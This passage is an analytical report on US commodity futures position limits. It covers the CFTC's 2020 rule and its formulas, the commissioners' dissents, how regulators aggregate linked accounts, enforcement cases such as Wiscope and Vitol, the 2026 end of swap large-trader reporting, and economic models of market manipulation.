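| Seven other farm contracts | Live cattle, rice, cocoa, coffee, orange juice and two kinds of sugar | Spot month only |
| Four energy contracts | Crude oil, natural gas, gasoline and heating oil | Spot month only |
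| Five metals contracts | Gold, silver, copper, platinum and palladium | Spot month only |

The CFTC based its finding on businesses' reliance on these contracts when they buy and sell the physical goods, and on the goods' special importance to the national economy. Those are good reasons to expect a disruption in crude oil to do more damage than one in a minor commodity. They are weaker evidence of how likely a disruption is or whether a limit would prevent it, which the associations had wanted the agency to judge.

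Limits on the 16 newly covered contracts applied from January 1, 2022. They included the first federal limit on silver, nearly 42 years after the Hunts' collapse. The aggregation rule, which had covered only the nine older contracts, now covers all 25.

Contracts linked to the core ones also count toward the limits. For example, an exchange may list a gas future that pays out in cash at the final price of NYMEX's gas contract, and a trader who holds both has to stay within limits on both. Contracts on a broad commodity index or a monthly average price do not count. CFTC staff published a list of linked contracts later in 2020 but said it was not exhaustive, so traders sometimes have to judge whether a contract counts.

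Swaps have counted toward the limits since January 1, 2023, but only if their material terms are identical to those of a covered contract. A swap can differ in size and still count, whether or not it goes through a clearing house. Its delivery date may differ by less than one day, or less than two for natural gas. Commissioner Brian Quintenz argued that this narrow definition lets traders know which swaps count. The drawback is that two swaps can gain and lose almost the same amount of money, yet only one may count because the other delivers a few days later.

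### The spot-month limit

For each core contract, the exchange estimates the deliverable supply and the CFTC checks the estimate. The spot-month limit may be no more than a quarter of it:

Spot-month limit ≤ 0.25 × deliverable supply

Chicago wheat's limit of 1,200 contracts, up from 600, therefore implies a deliverable supply of at least 4,800 contracts, or 24 million bushels. Spot-month limits rose mainly because the CFTC had not updated its supply estimates since 1999.

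In some markets the limit also falls as expiry approaches. According to the notes in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR Pt. 150, App. E*), the crude oil limit falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the three business days before the last day of trading. The live cattle limit falls from 600 to 300 to 200.

The spot-month limit applies separately to contracts that end in delivery and contracts that settle in cash, so a trader may not offset one against the other. A trader who is long 5,000 wheat contracts for delivery and short 5,000 that settle in cash has a net position of zero, but could still demand 25 million bushels of wheat, more than the minimum deliverable supply implied by the limit. Under the rule, the trader is 3,800 contracts over the limit in each type of contract.

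Separate limits also let a trader hold the maximum twice, for instance 1,200 wheat contracts for delivery and another 1,200 that settle in cash. A trader who forced up the price of the contracts for delivery would profit on the cash-settled ones as well.

Natural gas has looser rules. A trader may hold 2,000 contracts for delivery, another 2,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange that lists them, and the equivalent of 2,000 in private swaps. Three exchanges listed cash-settled contracts in 2020, so the total was 10,000. A trader who holds no contracts for delivery may hold 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and the equivalent of 10,000 in swaps, or 40,000 in all.

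The condition for the higher limit sensibly keeps a trader from using a position in the delivery contract to move the final price and profit on a much larger position elsewhere. Even 40,000 contracts is well below the nearly 100,000 that Amaranth was short at the end of August 2006. But Amaranth had moved its position from one exchange to another in this market, so counting each exchange separately is an odd lesson to draw from that episode. It also raises the total a trader may hold whenever another exchange lists a similar contract. Commissioner Dawn Stump defended the arrangement for gas on the grounds that the exchanges had used a similar one for about a decade.

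### The limit in other months

Outside the spot month, the CFTC bases the limit on open interest. The formula allows 10 percent of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5 percent of the rest. If Q is open interest and L is the limit:

- L = 0.10 × Q, when Q is 50,000 or less
- L = 5,000 + 0.025 × (Q − 50,000), when Q is more than 50,000

For a market with one million contracts outstanding, the first 50,000 add 5,000 to the limit and the other 950,000 add 23,750. The limit is therefore 28,750 contracts, or about 2.9 percent of the market.

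The 2011 rule used the same percentages for newly covered commodities but applied the 10 percent rate only to the first 25,000 contracts. The two formulas compare as follows:

| Open interest | Limit under 2011 formula | Limit under 2020 formula | 2020 limit as share of open interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,125 | 5,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 4,375 | 6,250 | 6.3% |
| 400,000 | 11,875 | 13,750 | 3.4% |
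| 1,000,000 | 26,875 | 28,750 | 2.9% |

The new formula adds 1,875 contracts to the limit in every market with open interest of at least 50,000 contracts. This raises the limit by 60 percent in the smallest market in the table but only 7 percent in the largest. In large markets, growth in open interest can raise the limit far more than the new formula does. If open interest doubled from one million to two million contracts, the limit would rise from 28,750 to 53,750.

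The declining percentage keeps any one trader from dominating a large market. Ten speculators at the limit could hold every long position in a market of 50,000 contracts, while it would take at least 35 in a market of one million. Some of those 35 could be companies with the same owner, if they qualify to be counted separately.

The CFTC writes the levels determined by the formula into its regulations as fixed numbers, so they do not change daily with open interest. The new limits were higher than the old ones for most of the nine farm contracts and unchanged for oats. Cotton has an extra restriction, under which a speculator may hold 11,900 contracts in all months combined but only 5,950 in any single month.

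### What exchanges decide

For the other 16 core contracts, including silver and natural gas, exchanges choose between fixed limits and accountability levels outside the spot month. A speculator building a position like the Hunts' or Amaranth's in distant months would therefore face either an exchange limit or questions from the exchange about the position, but no fixed federal limit until the spot month.

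Exchanges must also set their own limits wherever a federal limit exists, and these can't be higher than the federal limit. An exchange can change its limits quickly. CME cut its spot-month limit for palladium four times between 2014 and 2017, from 650 contracts to 50.

For physical commodities outside the 25, exchanges must generally set spot-month limits at or below a quarter of deliverable supply. They can use another method if the CFTC accepts that it reduces the threat of manipulation. For other months, they again choose between limits and accountability levels, and the regulations suggest several formulas but require none.

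### Hedges under the new rule

A bona fide hedge now has to pass three tests:

- It stands in for a purchase or sale that the trader has made or will make in the physical market.
- It is an economically sensible way to reduce price risk in a commercial business.
- The risk comes from a possible change in the value of the business's assets, debts or services, including those it expects to have.

Under the new definition, a hedge must always stand in for a physical transaction, not just "normally" as before. This change ended the exemption that J. Aron had obtained in 1991. A dealer who sells a swap to a pension fund can no longer exceed the limit to cover it. A dealer can still exceed the limit to cover a swap sold to an airline protecting itself against fuel prices, because the swap is a hedge for the airline. Dealers with old exemptions had until January 1, 2023, to comply.

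The CFTC broadened the definition of a hedge for commercial firms by adding five kinds of transaction to its list of approved hedges, including "anticipated merchandising", in which a firm hedges goods it expects to buy and resell. A trader with a listed hedge can exceed the federal limit without the CFTC's permission, but still needs the exchange's permission to exceed the exchange's own limit.

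Firms can also hedge different parts of a business separately. Suppose one division of a grain company owns 5 million bushels of wheat and another has promised to deliver 4 million at a fixed price. The company as a whole is exposed to a fall in price on only 1 million bushels, or 200 contracts. Under the new rule, it can generally hedge the first division's wheat with 1,000 contracts and leave the second division's sales unhedged, as long as it measures risk consistently and is not trying to evade the limit. This freedom is useful to businesses, but it allows a position five times as large as the company's overall risk.

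In 2013, the CFTC proposed that when a trader hedged one commodity with another, the two prices must have had a correlation of at least 0.80 over three years. It later dropped that requirement, so an airport supplier can now hedge jet fuel with heating oil futures without passing a fixed statistical test.

### The dissents and the majority's answers

Commissioners Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz voted against the rule. Berkovitz, the former general counsel who had written the agency's history of position limits, objected most strongly to how it handled hedges not on the approved list. A trader can apply to an exchange for permission to use such a hedge. Once the exchange agrees, the trader may exceed the federal limit while the CFTC takes up to ten business days to review the decision. A trader with a sudden need can exceed the limit first and apply within five business days, and the CFTC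 then has two days to review the decision.

Berkovitz argued that this illegally handed the CFTC's authority to private companies. Stump answered that the CFTC still makes the final decision and that a trader who relies on an exchange's approval risks having to reduce the position later. But that risk is fairly small, because a trader who applied in good faith does not commit a violation even if the CFTC rejects the application.

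CME's experience supports Berkovitz here. If CME rejects the application of a trader who has exceeded a limit, it treats the trader as a violator. It urged the CFTC to adopt the same policy, saying that the prospect of a penalty deterred abuse. This advice is more persuasive because an exchange has little commercial reason to ask for harsher treatment of its customers. The majority praised the exchanges' expertise elsewhere in the rule but did not follow CME's advice.

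Behnam's main objection was that the CFTC was deferring to the exchanges in administering and overseeing the limits. He also criticized the decision to leave 16 commodities without federal limits outside the spot month. He wrote that Congress had told the CFTC to set limits, and that accountability levels are not limits. He warned that exchanges have different interests from the regulator and cannot oversee trading on other platforms. The Amaranth case had already shown the second problem.

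Quintenz replied that contracts are most vulnerable to manipulation in the spot month, when futures and physical prices have to converge, and that limits do the least harm to trading then. He doubted that limits should be used against long price trends at all. Palladium rose 76 percent in 2018 and 2019, although it had the smallest limit of any core contract. This is a fair argument about lasting shortages, but Behnam was also concerned about large positions that build up before the spot month and can disturb prices when traders enter or exit them.

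Berkovitz also thought the higher limits would make room for the index funds whose exemptions the rule had just ended. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, answered that open interest in the older grain contracts had doubled or tripled, so the new limits were the same share of the market as those of 2011. The percentages do match, but open interest includes the index funds' own contracts. If the funds hold more contracts, the formula produces a higher limit the next time the CFTC applies it, whether or not the market can absorb large positions better.

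The commissioners also disagreed about the law. Berkovitz thought it implausible that Congress had made limits harder to impose just after a financial crisis. He noted that the 1981 rule requiring exchanges to set limits had not depended on a finding for each commodity. Stump read the statute as an order to impose whatever limits the CFTC found necessary. Her reading fits the reference to paragraph 1 better, but Berkovitz's better fits the deadlines and what many of the law's supporters said they wanted.

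Both dissenters asked why the CFTC had not first finished studying the oil market's collapse that spring. On April 20, 2020, the day before the May crude oil contract stopped trading, its price fell from $17.73 a barrel to minus $37.63, which meant sellers were paying buyers to take the oil.

Berkovitz drew attention to "trading at settlement", in which two traders agree to deal at the day's closing price before anyone knows what it will be. Suppose a trader agrees to buy 10,000 contracts this way and then sells 10,000 in the market before the close. The limit does not apply because the trader's net position is zero. But the sales may push the closing price down, which makes the trader's purchases cheaper. The CFTC had already brought two manipulation cases involving such orders in crude oil.

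J. W. T. Duvel had complained of similar heavy one-day selling in 1931. The 2020 rule did not address trading at settlement, and the majority said only that the CFTC would keep analyzing the events of April 20 and might change the limits later.

### Limits in 2026

In June 2026, the US federal limits were still in *Appendix E to Part 150* of the Code of Federal Regulations. By then Britain had gone further than the United States in relying on exchanges, by letting trading venues set limits. In the European Union, national regulators have set limits since 2018. Tunstead (2026) reported in *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* that the German energy company RWE wanted the EU to follow Britain.

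A venue can respond to a shortage faster than a public agency can change a regulation, but it earns money from the traders it would restrict and may not see their positions elsewhere. RWE trades energy, so its support is better evidence of what large traders prefer than of which system protects the market. The American system lies between the two. It sets a federal ceiling in the spot month for 25 contracts and gives exchanges more freedom everywhere else.

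Exchanges have also begun to offer contracts on computing power, meaning the use of the specialized chips that run AI systems. In August 2026 CME was still waiting for the CFTC to finish reviewing its contract. CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi, a prediction-market exchange, already offered a similar product (Bautzer 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

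Computing power is not among the 25 core commodities, so the 2020 rule sets no federal limit for it. If an exchange applied the usual spot-month formula, which caps the limit at 25 percent of deliverable supply, it would have to decide which computing hours count as deliverable. Suppose a contract covers 1,000 hours on one type of chip, and data centers own 20,000 of these chips. In a 30-day month the chips can provide 14.4 million hours, enough for 14,400 contracts, so the limit could be as high as 3,600 contracts. But if customers have already leased 15,000 of the chips for the year, the remaining 5,000 can supply only 3,600 contracts, and the limit should be no more than 900.

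Computing time also cannot be stored, so in a squeeze nobody could bring in last month's unused hours the way merchants once brought in grain from other towns. But a trader who took delivery of too many hours would have to use or resell them before they expired.

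## How regulators find linked accounts, and the enforcement record, 1979 to 2026

To enforce a limit, a regulator needs to know how many contracts each trader holds, but most traders hold theirs through brokers. Each day the exchanges send the CFTC the positions of their clearing members, the firms that deal directly with the clearing house. These figures separate a firm's own contracts from its customers' but do not name the customers. In a CFTC example, one firm's customers are long 2,450 corn contracts, and one person could own most of them and thousands more at other firms.

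### From many accounts to one total

Brokers give the CFTC the names of customers with large positions. If a customer's position in any delivery month is at or above a set level when the market closes, the broker reports the customer's whole position in that commodity. The level ranges from 25 contracts in some markets to more than 1,000 in others. Together, the reports usually cover 70 to 90 percent of open interest.

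When an account first reaches the reporting level, the broker also files Form 102, which identifies who controls the account's trading and whether the account is related to any other through control or a financial interest. The CFTC can then require the trader to fill in a longer form, Form 40, and keep the answers up to date. Staff use the forms to decide whether the account belongs to a new trader or to one they already know, in which case they add the account to that trader's total.

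The forms have become more detailed. According to the CFTC's *2023 Supporting Statement 3038-0103* (2023), brokers must now list the trading accounts that make up each account they report. The CFTC can also use Form 71 to ask about omnibus accounts, in which one firm holds many customers' contracts under its own name. A separate part of Form 102 covers accounts with heavy trading, even if they hold few contracts at the end of the day.

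Suppose Jane Smith trades Chicago wheat in the spot month, when the limit is 1,200 contracts, and the reporting level is 150.

| Broker | Account name | Long contracts | How the CFTC connects it to Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jane Smith | 450 | Her own name |
| B | Prairie Fund | 500 | Form 102 names her as the person who controls trading |
| C | Lakeside Trading | 400 | Her Form 40 lists it as a company she controls |
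| D | Jane Smith | 100 | It does not, because the account is too small to report |

No single account is near the limit, but the three reported accounts add up to 1,350 contracts, so the CFTC can see that Smith is at least 150 over. Her real total is 1,450. If she leaves Lakeside off her Form 40 and a friend is listed as its owner and controller, the CFTC sees only 950 contracts and has no reason to object.

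The fourth account shows that a trader can also avoid detection by splitting a position among brokers. A trader with 149 contracts at each of 20 brokers would hold 2,980, almost two and a half times the limit, without appearing in any large-trader report. Arthur Cutten kept his grain accounts just under the reporting level for the same reason.

The CFTC checks brokers' reports against the exchanges' figures. It inquires if a broker's reports show its large traders holding more contracts than the broker does, or if a broker has a huge position but reports few large traders. The second check might expose a small broker that carries dozens of hidden accounts, but it would probably miss 149 contracts among those of other customers at a busy firm.

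Brokers also make mistakes. In November and December 2024, HSBC Securities grouped several customers under the same account numbers and so reported wrong positions, according to FX News Group's *CME Group fines HSBC Securities for alleged rule violations*. This kind of error can make unrelated customers look like one trader. An incorrect setting in Marex's back-office software duplicated customers' positions (FX News Group's *CME Group fines Marex Capital Markets for alleged rule violations*), which can make a trader look twice as large.

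Exchanges also monitor positions, and can do so during the trading day. The CFTC's *Market Surveillance Rule Enforcement Review of the New York Mercantile Exchange* (2016) covered the year to March 2015, when 24 people, 14 of them full time, monitored NYMEX and its sister exchange Comex. Their software flagged traders who exceeded a limit between the opening and the close, and staff investigated every potential violation. As described, this is much stricter than NYMEX's treatment of Amaranth in 2006, when two warning letters were standard. The CFTC found no deficiencies, but it reviewed only a sample of files and did not try to find every failure. It recommended changing how the exchanges handled hedging exemptions.

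Exchanges may also learn more than the CFTC does about corporate links. According to FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a set of slides for traders, ICE Futures U.S. requires a group that asks it to count affiliates separately to send an organizational chart, a list of the accounts and its written procedures for keeping trading information separate. Under the CFTC staff's relief, an owner doesn't have to file anything unless asked.

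### Special calls and the Wiscope case

The CFTC can supplement routine reports with a "special call", a demand for information about who owns or controls particular positions. It seldom makes one, but the power is useful when someone trades through several firms and staff suspect that the daily reports are incomplete. An early test of this power involved Wiscope S.A., a Swiss firm that held coffee futures in New York for its clients.

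In November 1978 the CFTC asked Wiscope who held the coffee contracts on its books on three dates that month, how many each client owned or controlled, and whether the clients were hedging or speculating. Without the answers, the agency could not tell whether the contracts belonged to dozens of unconnected clients or to one. Wiscope refused because, it said, its clients had told it to keep their business confidential, and revealing it without their consent would be a crime in Switzerland.

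On March 19, 1979, the CFTC ordered Wiscope to liquidate all its American futures by April 13. It also barred the firm from the markets until it showed that it would comply with requests for information. The CFTC based this order on Wiscope's failure to respond, without finding that anyone had exceeded a position limit.

Wiscope never had to sell, because the courts suspended the order while it appealed. In August, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, set the order aside in *Wiscope S.a., Petitioner, v. the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Respondent* (1979). Under the CFTC's rules, only the commissioners could make a special call. The minutes of their meeting mentioned a sister company in London, Wiscope Trading Ltd., but not the Swiss firm.

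The CFTC then found a tape of the meeting, published an edited transcript and relied on it as a public record. The judges called this unacceptable, although they acknowledged that the transcript suggested the commissioners had meant to include both companies. The CFTC, which was trying to find out who was behind a company, lost because its minutes named the wrong affiliate.

The judges did not decide whether Swiss secrecy law could excuse a refusal. If it could, any trader could avoid disclosure by using a broker in a country with strict secrecy laws. The threat of liquidation addresses this by making the broker choose between its clients' privacy and its access to American markets. But liquidation also forces out clients who have done nothing wrong.

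### Vitol's affiliate

The clearest recent case of a concealed link involves Vitol, an international energy trading group. Vitol Inc. in Houston and an affiliate, Vitol Capital Management, both traded on NYMEX. In June 2007 they learned that the exchange misunderstood their relationship, including how well they kept trading information from each other. They had only limited barriers to sharing that information and did not correct the mistake, so NYMEX counted their positions separately until March 2009.

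In the CFTC's *In the Matter of Vitol Inc. and Vitol Capital Management Ltd*, the two companies agreed in September 2010 to pay $6 million without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC found that they had willfully failed to disclose facts NYMEX needed to decide whether to combine their positions, though it did not find that they had lied to the exchange.

The CFTC also did not say how many contracts either company held or whether the total exceeded any limit. Because it charged concealment, it did not have to prove that the two companies were really one trader. But it did have to prove willfulness, which it need not do in an ordinary position limit case because liability is strict. Proving willfulness usually requires evidence of what employees knew, such as emails or testimony.

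The CFTC (2010) thanked British and Swiss regulators for their help. Such cooperation makes foreign affiliates easier to investigate than Wiscope was, but the CFTC still has to know which companies to ask about.

### Excesses without a hidden affiliate

Most of the recent federal cases are less dramatic. In 2024 Vitol paid another penalty, this time for exceeding limits on five days in 2022. The positions come from the CFTC's *In the Matter of Vitol, Inc. and Vitol SA* (2024):

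| Date in 2022 | Commodity | Position | Limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 17 | Crude oil | 7,484 | 6,000 | 25% |
| May 18 | Crude oil | 7,091 | 5,000 | 42% |
| June 15 | Crude oil | 6,074 | 6,000 | 1% |
| June 16 | Crude oil | 6,594 | 5,000 | 32% |
| December 5 | Live cattle | 771 | 600 | 29% |

Between May 17 and 18, Vitol's oil position shrank by 393 contracts, but its excess over the limit grew because the limit fell by 1,000. To comply, a firm has to plan for the lower limit before it takes effect.

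The oil positions were options on NYMEX and ICE, which the CFTC converted into equivalent futures and added together. The CFTC (2024) described this as its first charge for exceeding a limit across several exchanges. It did not say how Vitol had divided the options between the two. If Vitol had split them evenly on May 17, it would have held the equivalent of 3,742 contracts on each exchange, well below the limit.

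Vitol reported its own breach of the cattle limit and sold the extra contracts the next morning. It paid the CFTC $500,000 for all five days of violations, compared with $6 million in 2010 for concealment, and paid CME separately for the cattle breach. The CFTC cited the Hunts' soybean case to explain why it did not have to prove intent.

FIA lists five other federal settlements since 2021:

| Year | Trader | Violation | Penalty |
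|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AG Processing | Exceeded the all-months limit in soybean meal | $400,000 |
| 2023 | Challenger Life Company | Exceeded limits in platinum | $150,000 |
| 2023 | Easterday | Fraud, and exceeded exchange limits in cattle | $1 million |
| 2024 | A swap dealer | Exceeded natural gas limits and monitored them poorly | $1.5 million |
| 2024 | A trading firm | Exceeded the natural gas spot-month limit many times | $800,000 |

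Both gas cases involved exemptions. The trading firm held conditional exemptions from two exchanges but still exceeded the federal limit many times over 14 months. The swap dealer thought it had an exemption but did not meet the requirements. It also had no adequate system to warn its managers when a position was near the limit or relied on an exemption improperly. Gas traders can hold far more cash-settled contracts if they hold none for delivery, so a firm that loses track of one desk's position can easily apply the wrong limit to another's.

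These cases look more like internal counting errors than attempts to hide who owned what. A better warning system would probably have prevented them, but it would not stop a firm from deliberately making its affiliate look independent.

Misleading an authority has generally drawn larger penalties than exceeding a limit. Vitol's penalty in 2010 was $6 million, and the CFTC's *Enforcement Actions* lists a $3.25 million penalty against Olam Group for false, misleading or inaccurate reports of cotton sales. The Olam penalty alone is more than twice the largest in the table. This makes sense, because the CFTC can correct an excess it can see, but false information from traders prevents it from counting positions correctly.

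### Exchange fines and the profits behind them

Exchanges handle far more cases than the CFTC. *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices*, a report by the economic consulting firm Cornerstone Research, counted 846 notices from CME's four exchanges between 2018 and 2024. Sixty cited Rule 562, which covers position limit violations. The fines in those 60 notices totaled about $1.8 million, an average of $30,000 each. The six federal settlements since 2021 ranged from $150,000 to $1.5 million.

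| Year | All CME notices | Fines in cases involving position or margin limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 135 | $1,035,000 |
| 2019 | 158 | $983,000 |
| 2020 | 137 | $1,073,000 |
| 2021 | 101 | $1,028,000 |
| 2022 | 68 | $305,000 |
| 2023 | 125 | $925,000 |
| 2024 | 122 | $1,251,000 |

The last column is a rough guide at best. It includes brokers that broke margin rules, and some of the money was for other conduct because one notice can cite several rules. In 2025 the number of CME notices stayed about the same while total penalties fell (Traders Magazine's *CME Group Disciplinary Activity Remained Steady in 2025* (2026)).

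Many exchange cases are small. On January 28, 2026, a retail trader ended the day with the equivalent of 332.7 feeder cattle contracts, 10.9 percent over the limit of 300, and liquidated the next day, according to FX News Group's *CME Group fines retail trader for alleged position limit violations*. In July 2025, CME fined a trader $3,000 for requesting a hedging exemption too late, after exceeding the limit.

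Published findings seldom state the profit from a violation, so it can rarely be compared with the penalty. Only 12 percent of all the CME notices required anyone to give up gains. In one case that allows a comparison, ICE fined a trading firm $20,000 in September 2025 for exceeding its exemption during the day and made it give up $6,729 in profits.

The fine was about three times the profit, but whether it would deter a deliberate violation depends on the chance of getting caught. A trader who expects to make $6,729, and would have to pay $26,729 if caught, comes out ahead on average if that chance is below about one in four. The chance is probably much higher for an excess in a single account under the trader's own name, because the exchange's software checks for this. It could be much lower for contracts split among accounts with no visible connection, so the penalty would have to be many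 times the profit to have the same effect.

### Groups nobody has found

Enforcement figures include only the linked accounts that somebody discovered. Suppose regulators uncover eight hidden groups in a decade. There were ten such groups if regulators catch 80 percent of them, but 200 if they catch 4 percent. The eight cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth, so a short list of cases like Vitol's could mean that concealment is rare or that it usually works.

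The exchange figures do not show how many of the known cases involved linked accounts. Only a few of the notices Cornerstone counted cited Rule 559, which contains CME's aggregation provisions. But if CME combined two accounts and found them over the limit, it would probably cite Rule 562, as it would for a single account.

Changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. CME issued 68 notices in 2022 and 125 in 2023, but misconduct is unlikely to have almost doubled in a year. The number also depends on how many investigators an exchange has, what they look for and how long their cases take. By late 2025, the CFTC's enforcement staff were giving priority to manipulation and harm to investors over compliance failures. As of March 2026, the latest federal case on FIA's list was 18 months old.

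Most of the known facts also come from settlements, in which a company may accept a penalty to avoid the cost of a trial. In June 2026 the CFTC rescinded its policy of refusing to settle with anyone who continued to deny its findings (Federal Register, 2026). Vitol had to promise in both its settlements not to dispute the findings in public. Future defendants may be freer to give their own version of events, which would help outsiders judge the evidence but could leave more facts in dispute.

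### The end of routine swap reports

In 2011 the CFTC began to require large-position reports for swaps on physical commodities, under Part 20 of its rules. The reports were meant to help it identify major traders, reconstruct market events and bring cases (Flanagan 2011, *CFTC Provides Relief from Large Trader Rule*). The agency planned to drop the requirement once swap data repositories, central databases of swap transactions, could show it each trader's position.

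In June 2024 the CFTC was still seeking approval to continue the Part 20 position reports (CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2024)). On July 17, 2026, it stopped requiring clearing organizations, clearing members and swap dealers to file these reports, whether daily or event-based, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026).

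The industry had campaigned for this since at least 2017. *Sunset of Large Trader Reporting (LTR) for Physical Commodity Swaps* (2026), a letter from ISDA, FIA and SIFMA with earlier submissions attached, argues that the CFTC can add up each trader's swaps itself. The repositories already send it a record of every open swap in a standard format, including the counterparty, product, quantity, price and term. The associations also say Part 20 costs some firms well over $1 million a year.

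The CFTC had estimated an average burden of 14.33 hours per respondent, which would cost only about $7,200 even at $500 an hour. That estimate is hard to believe for a task that required firms to convert swaps into equivalent futures and follow a 90-page guidebook, though the associations had an obvious reason to emphasize the expense.

CFTC officials also said that they made "limited use" of the reports, according to FTF News. If the reports were little used, there was little reason to make firms pay for them, but the limited use also raises the question of how closely the agency had been watching swap positions. FIA's slides from that March listed the CFTC's monitoring of compliance with limits on swaps as a topic for discussion.

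The associations also argued that Part 20 collected the wrong information. It covered any swap whose price was linked, even indirectly, to one of the listed futures contracts, while position limits apply only to swaps with identical material terms. This is a good reason not to use the reports as a direct test of compliance, but a weaker reason to abolish them, because a broad report can reveal a trader who has moved from a limited contract into a close substitute. The repositories also hold that information, but CFTC staff have to look for it.

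Better data also will not resolve the dispute over which swaps count toward position limits. Many firms believe that a cash-settled swap does not count if its price is based on a physically delivered futures contract. In July 2022, a CFTC official told FIA informally that such a swap does count if its terms match those of a cash-settled futures contract. FIA and ISDA asked the commissioners in December 2022 to decide the question, and FIA reported in 2026 that they had not done so.

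The difference can be large. Suppose the crude oil limit is 6,000 contracts, and a trader holds 5,000 cash-settled futures and the equivalent of 3,000 in these swaps. The trader is 1,000 contracts under the limit on the industry's reading and 2,000 over it on the official's. Even with perfect data, the CFTC would still have to decide whether the swaps count toward the limit.

The CFTC can still make special calls for swap information, and firms must still keep the records, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *CFTC ends large trader reporting for commodity swaps* (2026). But special calls are a poor way to find traders nobody suspects yet.

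The 2026 order left the daily reports on futures in place. The CFTC (2024) had updated the rules for those reports two years earlier, originally giving brokers until June 3, 2026, to comply. For someone who trades both futures and swaps, the agency still receives the futures position from brokers each day, but it has to work out the swap position from the repositories' records before it can add the two.

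## Evidence on whether position limits work, 1971 to 2026

Adding up a trader's futures and swaps is useful only if limiting the total does some good. Supporters say position limits prevent corners, make prices less volatile and stop speculators from pushing prices up. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a corner can distort one delivery month without changing the average price over the year, and a price can climb for years without becoming volatile.

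CFTC economists drafted the broadest survey of this evidence, but the agency never finished it. Conaway (2016) released the draft in *Statement on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission Position Limits Literature Review* after the CFTC's chairman declined to. The economists concluded that no study settled the matter, and that people on either side who claimed otherwise were "simply incorrect".

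### Surveillance or limits, 1971 to 1981

When the Hunts challenged the soybean limit in court, they cited the Ham Study of 1971 and the Imel Study of 1973. The Seventh Circuit treated such material as "different opinions" about whether the market needed the limit and did not examine the studies' methods.

Officials were divided too. The advisory committee preferred surveillance to limits in 1976, after eight meetings and several joint hearings with the CFTC. It wanted traders to close their positions in an orderly way as each contract expired. A year later the CFTC's economists wrote that a large enough position could become "a perceptible market factor". According to Berkovitz, they recommended limits for markets that large speculators could influence because of the commodity, the way firms marketed it and the terms of the contract.

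Surveillance near expiry might stop a squeeze, but it would do little about a huge position in later months. After the silver crisis, the CFTC required limits in every futures market, although the economists had not recommended them everywhere.

### Why a larger position makes manipulation pay

Raising a price by a dollar costs a trader about the same whether he holds ten contracts or ten thousand, but he gains a thousand times more with ten thousand. The simplest example is a cash-settled contract, whose final payment depends on the price of the physical good. A trader who is long can buy the good at settlement to raise the payment. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that even traders with no special information can expect to profit this way.

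Zhang (2021), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, provides a formula for the size of the distortion. Suppose n traders can buy, sell and store natural gas, and only one of them holds futures. That trader is long c contracts, each of which pays the price of one unit of gas. Let k be the amount of extra gas a trader would hold for each dollar the price fell below the gas's value. The long trader then raises the settlement price by:

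Price rise = c ÷ (n × (n − 2) × k)

With five traders and k equal to 10, the results for two sizes of position are:

| Contracts held | Gas bought | Price rise | Gain on contracts | Cost of overpaying for gas and storing it | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 units | $2 | $600 | $300 | $300 |
| 150 | 30 units | $1 | $150 | $75 | $75 |

Halving the position halves the price rise and cuts the profit by three quarters. Some profit remains because the trader can always buy less gas and move the price less. A cap can stop manipulation altogether only if the trader also faces a fixed cost, such as the risk of prosecution. If the trader treats that risk as a $100 cost, manipulation earns $200 with 300 contracts but loses $25 with 150.

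*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) applies similar reasoning to contracts that pay out if an event happens, such as a team winning a match. If a $1,000 bribe raises the chance of a $1 payout by 20 percentage points, a trader with 4,000 contracts gains $800 on average, less than the bribe. But a trader who holds 8,000 contracts in two accounts, each within a limit of 4,000, gains $1,600. Nechepurenko therefore argues that limits must apply to the combined position across linked accounts and related contracts. The example leaves out price impact and the chance of getting caught. If these rise fast enough with position size, very large manipulations become unprofitable even without a limit.

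In Zhang's model, the price rise depends on the traders' total contracts, so a split position raises the price as much as a single one. Two of the five gas traders with 150 contracts each would together raise the price by $2, the same as one trader with 300. If they coordinated their purchases, they would distort the price more per contract, because each one's buying also helps the other.

Unconnected traders usually do less damage because some are long and others short. If all five hold 150 contracts and choose sides at random, the typical error in the settlement price is about $2.24, compared with $5 if all five are long. Herbert Hoover likewise argued in 1921 that small speculators largely cancel one another out. A cap on each trader therefore offers less protection when many traders follow the same strategy.

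More competition in the physical market would also help. If ten traders shared the same total storage capacity as the original five, the trader with 300 contracts would raise the price by only 75 cents. Kumar and Seppi found that as the number of manipulators grows, their profits fall to zero, but their trading still harms the market's liquidity.

Zhang suggests stricter limits for traders with more storage, because these traders move the settlement price more for each contract they hold. American rules tend to do the opposite, since firms with a lot of storage are often commercial ones that qualify for hedging exemptions. A long futures position gains from a higher settlement price whether its owner bought it to hedge or to speculate. But a limit tight enough to prevent all manipulation could leave these commercial firms unable to hedge.

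In one of Zhang's numerical examples, manipulation leaves everyone worse off, including the manipulators, because each suffers from the price errors the others create. A regulator who made them all hold smaller positions could help everyone. With other numbers, the manipulators would do better by holding larger positions, so a limit would protect hedgers at the manipulators' expense. But Zhang models a proportional reduction in everyone's position, not a fixed cap that affects only the largest traders.

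*Position limits for cash-settled derivative contracts* (Dutt and Harris, 2005) develops a model for setting position limits and recommends limiting the positions traders carry into final settlement when surveillance is insufficient. It also finds that existing limits were largely inconsistent with those derived from the model. The CFTC's economists thought Dutt and Harris had confused options regulated by the SEC with commodity contracts. The finding may therefore not apply to limits on wheat or gas, but it does show that a limit can be justified and still be set at the wrong level.

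### Models in which limits fail

ap Gwilym and Ebrahim (2013), in *Can position limits restrain ‘rogue’ trading?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, excessive speculation enriches other traders at the speculator's expense, so a rational speculator has no reason to attempt it. A limit is therefore unnecessary. It also does harm, because it increases other traders' market power and makes the market less efficient.

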